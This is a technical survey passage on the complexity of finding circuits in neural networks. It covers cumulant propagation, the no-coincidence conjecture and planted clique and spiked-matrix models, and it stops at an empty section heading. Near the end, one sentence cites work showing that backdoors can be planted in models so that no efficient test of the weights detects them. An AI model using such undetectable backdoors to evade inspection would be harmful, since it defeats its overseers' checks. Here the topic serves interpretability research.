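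Full access to the weights removes the difficulty of learning. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that computes a cryptographic function, which is probably impossible to learn from examples but trivial to learn from a full description. The same is true of the network built from a local generator, because its weights contain the secret seed.

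A network that is hard to learn from examples can therefore still have circuits that are easy to find. The binary search of Adolfi and colleagues finds a quasi-minimal circuit in polynomial time even in a network that nobody can learn from examples. Easy learning doesn't guarantee easy circuit discovery either. Two examples are enough to learn everything the clique network does on inputs 0 and 1, yet finding its minimum circuit is NP-hard.

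Two networks can even compute the same function with different circuits. Take three vectors $w_1,w_2,w_3$ of length 1 in the plane, at 120 degrees to one another, so that they sum to zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-t)=t$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(-w_i\cdot x)\quad\text{for every }x .$$

On the input $x=w_1$, both networks output 1. In the left network, one neuron contributes the whole 1, so the minimum circuit for that input has one neuron. In the right network, two neurons contribute 1/2 each, so the minimum circuit has two. No number of examples can show which network produced them. Awasthi and colleagues prove that this sign ambiguity is unavoidable in general, although it disappears when the weight vectors are linearly independent.

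Even an algorithm that recovers the weights exactly produces only the input to circuit discovery. A learner can sometimes produce a compact substitute for the target. For example, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues returns a small network. But that network consists of new neurons, whereas a circuit must be a subset of the original ones.

### Why "random-like" weights are not enough

Daniely and Vardi show that no generic property of random weights, such as linear independence, makes networks easy to learn over arbitrary inputs. Trained networks would therefore not be easy to learn in this sense merely because their weights share such a property. Suppose that a property holds for at least 90% of random networks, and that an algorithm learns every network with the property with probability at least 90%. The algorithm would then succeed on a random network with probability at least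 $0.9\times0.9=0.81$, which contradicts their theorem.

Their result doesn't transfer directly to circuits, but a simple reduction, which is not a published theorem, shows that the order in which the weights and input are chosen matters there too. Take a network with one hidden layer, no more hidden neurons than inputs, Gaussian first-layer weights and random output weights of +1 or −1. The weight vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so an adversary who has seen them can solve for an input that produces any chosen activations. Suppose the active neurons contribute 3, 5, 6 and −11 to the output. The last three contributions cancel, so the total is 3 and the first neuron alone is a faithful circuit.

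Finding such a cancellation among large whole numbers is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that finds a faithful circuit smaller than the set of active neurons, for most random weights and every input, would solve subset-sum. One would draw the weights, solve for the input and run the algorithm. This holds even if the circuit's output may differ from the network's by up to 1/4. However, the adversary needs an unrealistically precise input, because subset-sum is hard only for very large numbers. The reduction also fails for inputs chosen without regard to the weights.

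Training fits a network's weights to the data, so the weights and inputs aren't independent, even though no adversary tailors the inputs. An average-case theorem about circuits in trained networks would therefore need an assumption about weights and inputs together.

Daniely's 2026 paper instead makes an assumption about the task. Each example has many labels, and each label is a simple function of either the input or simpler labels, as "wheel" might help to define "car". Daniely proves that training a residual network (one whose layers add to their input) layer by layer can learn such a hierarchy efficiently, even when it is very deep. This assumption is much more specific than assuming random-like weights, and it requires training data with labels for the intermediate steps.

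## What can be worked out from the weights of a random network?

The strongest average-case theorem for algorithms that can read a network's weights is about estimating the network's average output, a simpler task than finding a circuit. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, for wide random networks, an algorithm can do this from the weights without running any inputs through the network. When the allowed error is small enough, this takes less computation than running many inputs and averaging the outputs.

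The network $M$ has $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and $L$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons. It has no biases, and its weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The algorithm receives the weights and estimates

$$\mathbb E_{X\sim \mathcal N(0,I_n)}\big[M(X)\big],$$

the average of each output over random Gaussian inputs. The usual method is sampling. Averaging over $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs gives an error of about $\varepsilon$, and each run takes about $n^2$ steps because each layer has $n^2$ weights. The total is about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

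This average is over inputs, for one network. Averaging over the weights as well would make the problem trivial, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so every output would average to zero. Wu and colleagues average over weights only to score the algorithm. Their theorems bound its mean squared error over random networks, so the algorithm could still be inaccurate on rare ones.

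### Passing a distribution through the layers

The algorithm is called cumulant propagation. At each layer, it keeps an approximate description of how the activations vary as the input varies. The description consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The exact definition uses averages of products:

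$$\mathbb E[X_1X_2\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{S\in\pi}\kappa[X_s:s\in S],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of dividing the $k$ variables into groups. For two variables this gives $\mathbb E[XY]=\kappa[X]\,\kappa[Y]+\kappa[X,Y]$, so $\kappa[X,Y]$ is the covariance.

The version that stops at second order, covariance propagation, works as follows.

1. Start with the input's means $\mu=0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma=I_n$.
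2. At each weight matrix $W$, replace $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^{\top}$.
3. At each layer of neurons, treat the weighted sums as Gaussian with these means and covariances. Calculate the mean and variance of each neuron's activation with a one-dimensional integral. For two different neurons $i$ and $j$, multiply the covariance by $c_ic_j$, where $c_i$ is the average slope of neuron $i$'s activation function.
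4. After the last weight matrix, return $\mu$.

If two ReLU neurons have weighted sums with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.1, each activation has mean $1/\sqrt{2\pi}\approx0.40$ and variance 0.34. The average slope of a ReLU neuron is the probability that it is active, here one half, so step 3 gives a covariance of $0.5\times0.5\times0.1=0.025$. The exact value is 0.0258. If the whole layer consists of such neurons, the weighted sum of a neuron in the next layer has a mean of 0.40 times the sum of its incoming weights, so the estimate depends on the particular network's weights.

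The shortcut for covariances is accurate because the correlation between different neurons in a wide random network is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$. It does not work for variances, because a neuron's correlation with itself is 1. In the example, the shortcut gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34, and a wider network would not reduce this error. The same problem affects every higher-order cumulant in which a neuron appears more than once, so the full algorithm also tracks cumulants of powers of the activations. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one for odd orders, the error stopped shrinking with width.

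### What the theorems guarantee

Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of about $1/n^K$ and takes about $n^{K+1}$ steps. For $K\ge3$, storing the cumulants more compactly reduces the number of steps to about $n^K$ without changing the answer. The algorithm sets $K$ according to the required error.

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden layers, as the width $n$ tends to infinity. The target error $\varepsilon$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$.

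| Version | Extra condition | Mean squared error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | none | $O(\varepsilon^2)$ | $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Basic cumulant propagation | none | $O(\varepsilon^2)$ | $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| Compact cumulant propagation | $\varepsilon^2=O(1/n^2)$ | $O(\varepsilon^2)$ | $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$ |

The basic version merely matches sampling's speed because $K$ must be a whole number. A squared error slightly below $1/n^{K-1}$ requires order $K$ and hence $n^{K+1}$ steps, which is about $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. The compact version is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$. With $n=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/1{,}000$, it takes about $10^9$ steps and sampling takes $10^{12}$, ignoring constants.

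ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover it, although Wu and colleagues expect that they could extend the proofs. Their experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the compact version beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers at order 4, it did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and colleagues did this work, reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

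The advantage is larger for rare events. In one experiment, each neuron in the last layer output 1 when its weighted sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability of exceeding 3. Third-order propagation estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,700 samples. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

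The main weakness of these methods is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their error grows like $(L/n)^K$, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, which launched a public contest to improve on the methods, acknowledges that they break down as depth grows. The contest's first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32. AIcrowd, the contest's host, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that third-order propagation gave a 46-fold gain at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32.

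### From an average to a circuit

Cumulant propagation returns one number per output and doesn't select any components, so it doesn't find circuits. Matching that number wouldn't make a circuit faithful, because a circuit can have the same average output as the full network and still give a different output on every input.

For checking a circuit, it would be more useful to estimate how much its output differs from the network's. Wu and colleagues estimated this difference between a random network of width 16 and a network of width 8 that they trained to imitate it. A similar calculation might work for a proposed circuit and its network.

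A circuit whose neurons are chosen without looking at the weights is a smaller random network, so an analysis of random weights can still apply to it. But a search uses the weights to pick the best of exponentially many circuits. The weights in the circuit it selects are no longer a typical random draw, so the estimate could be badly wrong for that circuit. The theorems don't rule this out, because they bound the average error over networks, which is far too weak to control the largest error over all circuits.

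Training causes a similar problem because it also selects weights. In the imitation experiment, training on the calculated mismatch worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because their guarantees are good only for random networks, not partly trained ones.

The theorems still matter for circuit discovery because they describe precisely how a network with no learned structure behaves. Covariance propagation predicts the mean and variance of every neuron, and a researcher can compare these predictions with values measured by running a trained network. A large discrepancy would show that the trained weights have structure that independent Gaussian weights lack, and roughly where it is. It wouldn't identify a circuit, and some circuits might cause no noticeable discrepancy. The Alignment Research Center expects discrepancies in trained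 networks because particular higher-order cumulants can become much more important there. It hopes to handle these discrepancies by updating the analysis at each training step.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

If a network has a property that random networks almost never have, we might expect something in its weights to explain it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a similar informal principle, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation.

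The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits. A circuit here is a complete arrangement of logic gates, not a subset of a neural network's components. It is reversible if every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so one can run the circuit backwards.

Let $C$ be a reversible logic circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. It has property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros. If $C$ behaved like a random permutation, each of their outputs would end in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$, so the probability of $P$ would be about

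$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=20$, about a million inputs should violate $P$, and the probability that none does is around $10^{-455{,}000}$. Yet some logic circuits satisfy $P$. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the $n$ final zeros into ones, which is a simple explanation of why $P$ holds.

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier $V$, which receives $C$ and a string of advice, such that:

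- for every $C$ with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible logic circuits, no advice makes $V$ accept.

Simpler versions failed. One used logic circuits with a single output bit and the property that the output is always 1. A verifier could test that property on a few random inputs without any advice. Under some natural distributions, the property also isn't surprising, because most random logic circuits are constant. Random reversible logic circuits avoid this second problem because they behave much more like random functions.

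### Why the verifier may make mistakes

One input that violates $P$ is enough to show that a logic circuit lacks it. Showing that a circuit has $P$ seems to require checking every relevant input, and deciding whether $P$ holds is coNP-hard. The conjecture requires the verifier to reject only 99% of random logic circuits. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without $P$, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

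In the weaker 99% version, the advice only needs to point out structure that could plausibly produce $P$, not prove that it does. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a logic circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. For an input that ends in $n$ zeros, only the middle $n$ bits affect how the output ends. These bits have $2^n$ possible settings, and each violates $P$ with probability about $2^{-n}$. The expected number of violating settings is about one, so $P$ holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. A verifier may accept all such logic circuits, including the 63% without $P$, because they are a tiny share of random logic circuits.

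The post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that 99% could be raised to any fixed percentage below 100%, under an extra assumption. In its argument, a logic circuit $C$ is a false positive if it lacks $P$ but some advice makes $V$ accept it. That advice and an input that violates $P$ together prove that $C$ is a false positive, so recognising false positives is in NP. Recognising logic circuits that lack $P$ is NP-complete, so there is a polynomial-time translation $f$ such that $f(C)$ lacks $P$ exactly when $C$ is a false positive.

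The improved verifier accepts $C$ only if $V$ accepts both $C$ and $f(C)$. If $C$ has $P$, then $f(C)$ also has $P$, so $V$ accepts both. The improved verifier accepts a false positive $C$ only if $f(C)$ is also a false positive. The extra assumption is that $f(C)$ is not a false positive for at least some fixed fraction $\delta$ of the false positives $C$. Repeating the step $m$ times then reduces the error rate from 1% to at most $0.01(1-\delta)^m$. With $\delta=0.1$, 22 repetitions reduce it to just under 0.1%.

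The assumption is uncertain because all false positives have structure that resembles $P$, and the translation might preserve that structure. Each repetition can also raise the running time to a higher power. The verifier stays polynomial for any fixed error rate, but the argument doesn't remove errors entirely, so it doesn't imply NP = coNP. Hilton, a co-author of the cumulant-propagation theorems, replied that the amplified version seemed plausible to him and that he didn't see why the extra assumption should be true. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Disproving it would be very hard, though, because that would also prove P ≠ NP.

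### A case with a known answer

Researchers at the center had earlier settled a simpler case, counting triangles in a graph. The graph has three groups of $n$ vertices, and each possible edge between different groups is present with probability about $1/\sqrt n$. A graph counts as a coincidence if it has more than about $n^{1.75}$ triangles, when the expected number is about $n^{1.5}$. The verifier must run in time proportional to the number of edges, because a verifier allowed any polynomial time could count the triangles directly.

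This case follows from a pigeonhole argument. With $n=10{,}000$ and edge probability 0.01, a typical graph has about a million triangles, and each vertex is in about 100. If a graph has ten million triangles, some vertex must be in at least 1,000. The advice is the label of that vertex. The verifier marks the vertex's neighbours, then goes through the list of edges once and counts those that join two marked vertices. In a random graph, almost certainly no vertex is in close to 1,000 triangles, so no advice works. The same approach extends to longer cycles.

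This supports the general conjecture only weakly, because an excess of triangles always leaves an obvious local trace. The informal notes *refuting NCP* express the suspicion that the principle holds in many simple systems for "dumb reasons" but not in general.

### Facts without a short explanation

Critics object that some mathematical facts may have no explanation shorter than the calculation that establishes them. For instance, there may be no way to see why a program stops after exactly 100 steps except to run it. Similarly, some logic circuits might have property $P$ with no explanation shorter than the calculation that shows they have it.

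Hilton replies that the principle covers only coincidences too unlikely to arise by chance among all the cases considered. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 cases. If something happens by chance in 1% of cases, it will happen in about ten of these, and there need not be a reason for any of them. By contrast, for $n=20$, the center's suggested distribution contains at most about $10^{70{,}000}$ logic circuits, and each has a probability of $10^{-455{,}000}$ of having property $P$ by chance, so not even one should have it by chance.

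This answers the example of the program, but it doesn't establish the conjecture. The calculation treats logic circuits as random permutations, and this model fails for circuits with $P$. If the conjecture is true, every such failure has a cause that short advice can reveal. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center found obvious structure when they generated small logic circuits with $P$, but large ones could behave differently. The center also thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably impossible to prove from the standard axioms of mathematics.

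Even if the conjecture is true, an explanation could be hard to find. For example, someone could cryptographically scramble a logic circuit so that its structure is hidden from anyone without a secret key. The key could serve as the advice, but perhaps nobody else could find it. The advice also needn't identify a small set of components or make sense to a human.

### Random networks instead of logic circuits

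John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for random neural networks that could replace the reversible logic circuits. Such networks should behave like random functions, with nearly independent outputs on different inputs. Here the inputs are fixed and the weights vary, the reverse of cumulant propagation.

Their main result tracks the correlation $k$ between a neuron's weighted sums on two different inputs, over random weights. Write the activation function as $\sigma=\sum_m a_m\mathrm{He}_m$, where the $\mathrm{He}_m$ are the Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian variables. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the correlation at the next layer is

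$$\mathcal C(k)=\frac{\sum_m a_m^2\,m!\,k^m}{\sum_m a_m^2\,m!}.$$

At $k=0$ only the term with $a_0$ remains, and $a_0$ is the average of $\sigma$ over a standard Gaussian. If this average is zero and $\sigma$ is nonlinear, the correlation shrinks exponentially with depth, provided neither input is a multiple of the other. If the average is nonzero, the correlation tends to a positive limit. Ordinary ReLU has a positive average, and a correlation of 0.5 grows to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 over three layers. Subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from the ReLU makes its average zero, and the correlation falls to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 instead. Tanh, an S-shaped curve through zero, already has zero average.

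Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and depth proportional to $\log n$. The property is that no input of 1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

As written, though, the property doesn't seem to be rare. There are $2^n$ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of violations is one. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have the property. The verifier would have to accept all of these when given suitable advice, but also reject 99% of random networks whatever the advice, which is impossible. This calculation is not a published result, and the problem looks easy to fix. If the property required that the first $n/2$ outputs are never all negative, about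 $2^{n/2}$ inputs should violate it, and the chance that none does would be around $e^{-2^{n/2}}$.

A harder problem is that the outputs are only approximately independent. For random reversible logic circuits of polynomial size, the remaining dependence is exponentially small. For neural networks, Dunbar and Aaronson show only that it is polynomially small, and making it exponentially small may require exponentially wide layers.

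## When can a circuit planted among random weights be found?

A planted model hides a known circuit at a random position among random weights, and an algorithm must find it from the resulting weights. The null model is the same distribution without the circuit, such as independent Gaussian weights. Researchers also plant circuits when they build test networks. The theory would apply to trained networks too if training adds a small structured part to the random starting weights.

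### Detection, recovery and certification

The best-studied planted problem is planted clique, in which each pair of $n$ vertices is joined with probability 1/2, and then $k$ vertices chosen at random receive every missing edge among them. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) distinguishes several tasks for such a model. Detection means deciding whether a graph contains a planted clique or came from the null model, in which no clique is planted. Recovery means identifying the clique's vertices. Certification means proving that a particular graph from the null model has no clique of $k$ vertices. A certifying algorithm may answer "maybe" but must never rule out a clique that exists.

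For a neural network, recovery would mean identifying the circuit's neurons, and certification would mean showing that no circuit of a given size exists, which is part of proving that a circuit is minimum.

A certified upper bound on clique size can be far above the size of the largest clique. A graph can be written as a matrix with 1 for an edge, −1 for a missing edge and 0 on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of $k$ vertices, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is at least $k-1$. For a random graph on $n$ vertices, the largest eigenvalue is about $2\sqrt n$. With a million vertices, this eigenvalue bound proves that no clique has more than about 2,000 vertices, but the largest clique has only about $2\log_2 n$, or 40.

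Exhaustive search can find a planted clique once it is larger than the cliques that occur by chance. Efficient methods work only when it is far larger. In a graph with a million vertices and a planted clique of size $k=10{,}000$, each clique vertex has about 5,000 more neighbours than a typical vertex. That is ten standard deviations, so picking the vertices with the most neighbours is enough to find the clique. Spectral methods, which use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix, work down to a clique size of about $\sqrt n=1{,}000$.

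Guessing lets polynomial-time algorithms find smaller cliques. If an algorithm guesses one vertex of the clique and keeps only that vertex's neighbours, it discards half the graph but none of the rest of the clique. Each correct guess makes the clique larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$ relative to the square root of the graph's size, but the algorithm must also try many wrong guesses. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) combines this idea with counts of small subgraphs. The running time is about $n^{2.37}$ for cliques of $0.33\sqrt n$ vertices and $n^{4.20}$ for cliques of $0.076\sqrt n$, where the best earlier exponents were 3 and 5. Some polynomial-time algorithm works for every constant multiple of $\sqrt n$, but the exponent grows as the constant shrinks.

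No known polynomial-time algorithm finds planted cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$. The planted clique conjecture states that none exists when $k\le n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. If so, clique sizes from about $2\log_2 n$ to $\sqrt n$ form a computational-statistical gap, where the graph contains enough information to locate the clique but no efficient algorithm can find it. Theorists still rely on the conjecture. For example, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases public-key encryption partly on a version that also rules out some slightly superpolynomial algorithms.

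### A distribution on which circuit discovery is probably hard

The conjecture implies that some planted circuits are hard to find, although this implication is not a published theorem. Adolfi and colleagues turn any graph into a network in which a small enough faithful circuit corresponds to a clique. Their construction can be applied to random graphs with $n$ vertices and a planted clique of, say, $k=n^{0.4}$ vertices. For large $n$, the planted clique is almost certainly the only clique of its size. A polynomial-time algorithm that found a faithful circuit within the size limit in most of these networks would therefore recover most planted cliques, which contradicts the conjecture.

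If the conjecture is true, the one-input query is hard on average, not only in the worst case, for a distribution that a simple program can sample. These hand-built networks don't resemble trained ones, but the result shows that drawing instances at random doesn't by itself make circuit discovery easy. A theorem proving that discovery is easy on average needs a distribution that excludes networks like these.

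### A spike in a weight matrix

The spiked matrix model, which adds a signal to a Gaussian matrix, is a planted model closer to ordinary weights. Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is a well-known example, where the task is to find a direction of unusually high variance that involves only a few of the measured variables.

Let $W$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of weights from one layer to the next, with

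$$W=\lambda\,uv^{\top}+Z .$$

The entries of $Z$ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/n$. The vectors $u$ and $v$ each have $k$ nonzero entries, all equal to $1/\sqrt k$. The nonzero entries of $v$ mark the circuit's neurons in the earlier layer, and those of $u$ mark its neurons in the later layer. Planting the circuit adds $\lambda/k$ to each of the $k^2$ weights between these two sets of neurons.

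The table compares three choices of $\lambda$ and $k$ at $n=10^6$, where the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.001. All figures except the singular values are in noise standard deviations, and bold marks a test that succeeds.

| Test | $\lambda=2$, $k=5{,}000$ | $\lambda=0.2$, $k=20$ | $\lambda=0.2$, $k=500$ | Largest value from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single planted weight | 0.4 | **10** | 0.4 | 7 |
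| Total of a planted row | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Largest singular value | **2.5** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total of the planted block | **2,000** | **200** | **200** | 355, 31 and 131 respectively |

With $\lambda=2$, the spike can be detected from the singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. Noise alone gives a largest singular value of about 2. A standard formula shows that a spike with $\lambda>1$ raises this to $\lambda+1/\lambda$, which is 2.5 here. The matching singular vector can also be used to find the planted neurons, because its entries are about 0.012 on the planted rows and typically about 0.0005 elsewhere. A spike with $\lambda<1$ leaves the largest singular value at about 2. Wein gives the same threshold of 1 for spectral detection in sparse PCA, where theorists call it the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

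With $\lambda=0.2$ and $k=20$, the circuit can be found from the individual weights even though the spectrum does not reveal it. Each planted weight is raised by 0.01, while the largest of the $10^{12}$ noise entries is only about 0.007. A cutoff of 0.008 almost certainly excludes the noise and keeps about 98% of the planted weights, which is enough to identify every planted row and column.

With $\lambda=0.2$ and $k=500$, all the fast tests fail. Each planted weight is raised by only 0.0004, as in the case with $\lambda=2$, but the block is now too small for the singular values to reveal it. A planted row's total rises by 0.2, while its noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the whole matrix rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation. An exhaustive search would find the circuit but is infeasible to run. The planted block's total is 200 standard deviations above its noise average,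 while the largest total expected from noise among all $10^{3{,}732}$ blocks of that size is about 131 standard deviations.

### Checking the hard case against the literature

*Submatrix localization* is the statisticians' name for finding such a block. The best efficient method for it is message passing, in which every row and column repeatedly updates a score for belonging to the block, using the scores of the others. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Submatrix localization via message passing*, analyse the symmetric version, where the same indices mark the planted rows and columns. Let $x_t$ be the square of the number of standard deviations by which the planted scores exceed the rest after $t$ rounds. In the notation used here, their recursion is

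$$x_{t+1}=\lambda^2e^{x_t},\qquad x_0=0 .$$

If $\lambda^2>1/e$ (about $\lambda>0.61$), the separation between the scores grows without limit. For $\lambda=0.7$ the sequence is 0.49, 0.80, 1.09, 1.46, 2.11, 4.0 and then 27. For $\lambda=0.2$ it starts at 0.040 and levels off at 0.042, so the planted scores never stand out. Message passing therefore lowers the threshold from the spectral method's 1 to about 0.61, but still fails by a wide margin in the hard case.

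Hajek and colleagues also give the condition under which exact recovery is possible at all. With a planted weight of $\mu$ noise standard deviations, it is

$$\mu\sqrt k>\sqrt{2\log k}+\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Here the left side is 8.94 and the right side is 8.78, so this example only just meets the condition for exact recovery. The condition for recovering all but a small share of the block is much looser. It requires $k\mu^2$, which is 80 here, to exceed $4\log(n/k)$, which is 30.

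Cai, Liang and Rakhlin (2015), in *Computational and Statistical Boundaries for Submatrix Localization in a Large Noisy Matrix*, treat separate row and column sets, as in the worked matrix. For blocks smaller than $\sqrt n$, the boundary for efficient algorithms is a planted weight of about one noise standard deviation, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The statistical boundary is about $\sqrt{(\log n)/k}$, which is 0.17 here. The planted weight of 0.4 lies between the two boundaries, as expected, but it is less than a factor of three below the efficient-algorithm boundary of 1, and the theorem doesn't determine factors of that size.

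Hardness results describe what happens as $n$ grows, and the answer depends on how $k$ grows with it, so they don't establish that this particular matrix is hard. Consider a method that guesses some of the planted columns and starts message passing from them. By the recursion above, about 30 correct columns out of the 500 would start it at $x=4.8$, just past the point where the scores begin to separate on their own. A random choice of 30 columns is entirely correct about once in $10^{99}$ attempts. If $k$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ and $\lambda$ stays fixed, the number of attempts grows only like $n^{15}$, so the method runs in polynomial time. If $k$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, the planted weights get weaker, the method needs ever more known columns, and no known algorithm is polynomial. In both cases, finding the circuit in the million-neuron matrix is impractical with known methods.

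### Evidence that the gap is real

As Wein notes, nobody can prove that planted problems are hard, even assuming P ≠ NP, so the evidence for hardness is conditional or limited to certain kinds of algorithm.

Reductions give conditional evidence that a planted problem is hard. A reduction converts one planted problem into another so that solving the new problem would also solve the original. A planted clique, written as a matrix of 1s and −1s, is already a block with a raised average. Cai and colleagues use a reduction from it to show that their computational boundary follows from the planted clique conjecture. If the conjecture is false, such reductions no longer support this boundary or similar ones for sparse PCA and for dense groups of vertices in graphs.

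Other results rule out restricted classes of algorithm. Statistical-query algorithms can use only approximate averages over the data, and sum-of-squares algorithms solve increasingly large convex optimisation problems. Kunisky and Mao list lower bounds for both on the planted clique problem, and note that a natural random-walk search also fails.

The most precise evidence for the planted block comes from low-degree polynomials. A polynomial in the data can act as an algorithm: counting a graph's edges has degree 1, and counting its triangles has degree 3, because each triangle is a product of three entries. Degrees of about $\log n$ are enough to imitate many spectral and message-passing methods. For recovery, let $x$ be 1 if a particular neuron belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The best that a polynomial $f$ of degree $D$ can do is

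$$\mathrm{MMSE}_{\le D}=\inf_{\deg f\le D}\ \mathbb E\big[(f(W)-x)^2\big].$$

If this error is no lower than the error from always guessing the average of $x$, even for degrees well above $\log n$, theorists take it as a sign that no polynomial-time algorithm works. *Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (Sohn and Wein, 2025) proves this kind of failure for the symmetric planted block whenever $\lambda$ is below the message-passing threshold, $1/\sqrt e \approx 0.61$, by a fixed proportion. The theorem covers degrees up to $1/(C\mu^2)$, for an unspecified constant $C$. In the worked case $1/\mu^2$ is 6.25, so the theorem may rule out nothing for that matrix. It is informative when $n$ is large and the individual weights are very weak.

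The conjecture that no efficient algorithm succeeds where low-degree polynomials fail has counterexamples. A determinant, for instance, is a polynomial of very high degree that a computer can evaluate quickly. Wein expects the conjecture to hold only for "natural" statistical problems, with a lot of symmetry and noise. Trained weights may have algebraic structure that puts them outside this class, in which case a low-degree lower bound would be weaker evidence about them than about a Gaussian matrix with a spike.

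### Knowing that a circuit exists without finding it

Detecting a planted circuit can be easy even when recovering it seems hard. In a larger matrix, with $n=10^8$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $k=100{,}000$, planting the circuit raises the sum of all the weights by 50,000, and the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of 10,000. Summing the weights therefore detects the circuit with an error rate below 1%. Recovery is statistically possible because $\mu\sqrt k$ is 15.8, above the required 10.9, but $\lambda$ is below the thresholds for both spectral methods and message passing.

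*Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (Schramm and Wein, 2020) gave the first low-degree evidence that such a gap is real. It also showed that part of the gap remains when the null model has the same means and covariances as the planted one, which makes detection harder. The gap therefore doesn't come only from a badly chosen null model. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that successful recovery would yield a detection test with very unequal error rates, and that low-degree bounds exclude such a test.

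A statistical anomaly in trained weights could therefore show that a network has learned something without helping anyone find the neurons responsible. Detection can also be hard. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that structure can be planted in a simple random-feature network so that, under standard assumptions, no efficient test of its weights detects it.

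### What an example of the behaviour changes

All these thresholds apply to an algorithm that sees only the weights. A circuit-discovery method usually also has inputs on which the network shows the behaviour, and in the spiked matrix this removes the difficulty. Suppose that the input activates exactly the 500 planted neurons in the earlier layer, so that the activations are $v$. The next layer then receives

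$$Wv=\lambda u+Zv .$$

Each planted row receives $0.2/\sqrt{500}\approx0.0089$, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001. The planted rows stand out by almost nine standard deviations, while the largest of a million noise values is about five standard deviations. One run of the layer therefore reveals the planted rows, which no known efficient algorithm can find from the weights alone. If the input also activates 500 irrelevant neurons equally strongly, the planted rows are still about six standard deviations above the noise, and most remain visible.

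This may partly explain why simple methods succeed in practice, since activation patching starts from prompts that researchers chose to produce the behaviour. But a good input doesn't always help. Circuit discovery in the clique network of Adolfi and colleagues is hard even though the input is known, because that input activates every vertex neuron equally. An average-case theorem would have to assume that the chosen inputs activate the circuit's neurons more than most other neurons.

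Even when the block can be found, it may not be a faithful circuit. The other 999,500 rows also respond to the input, each with a little noise, and later layers may add those responses together. Ablating those rows could then change the network's output even though the planted circuit is intact. A planted model for faithful circuits has to specify how later layers use the planted neurons and how much they use the rest.

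### Circuits that span several layers

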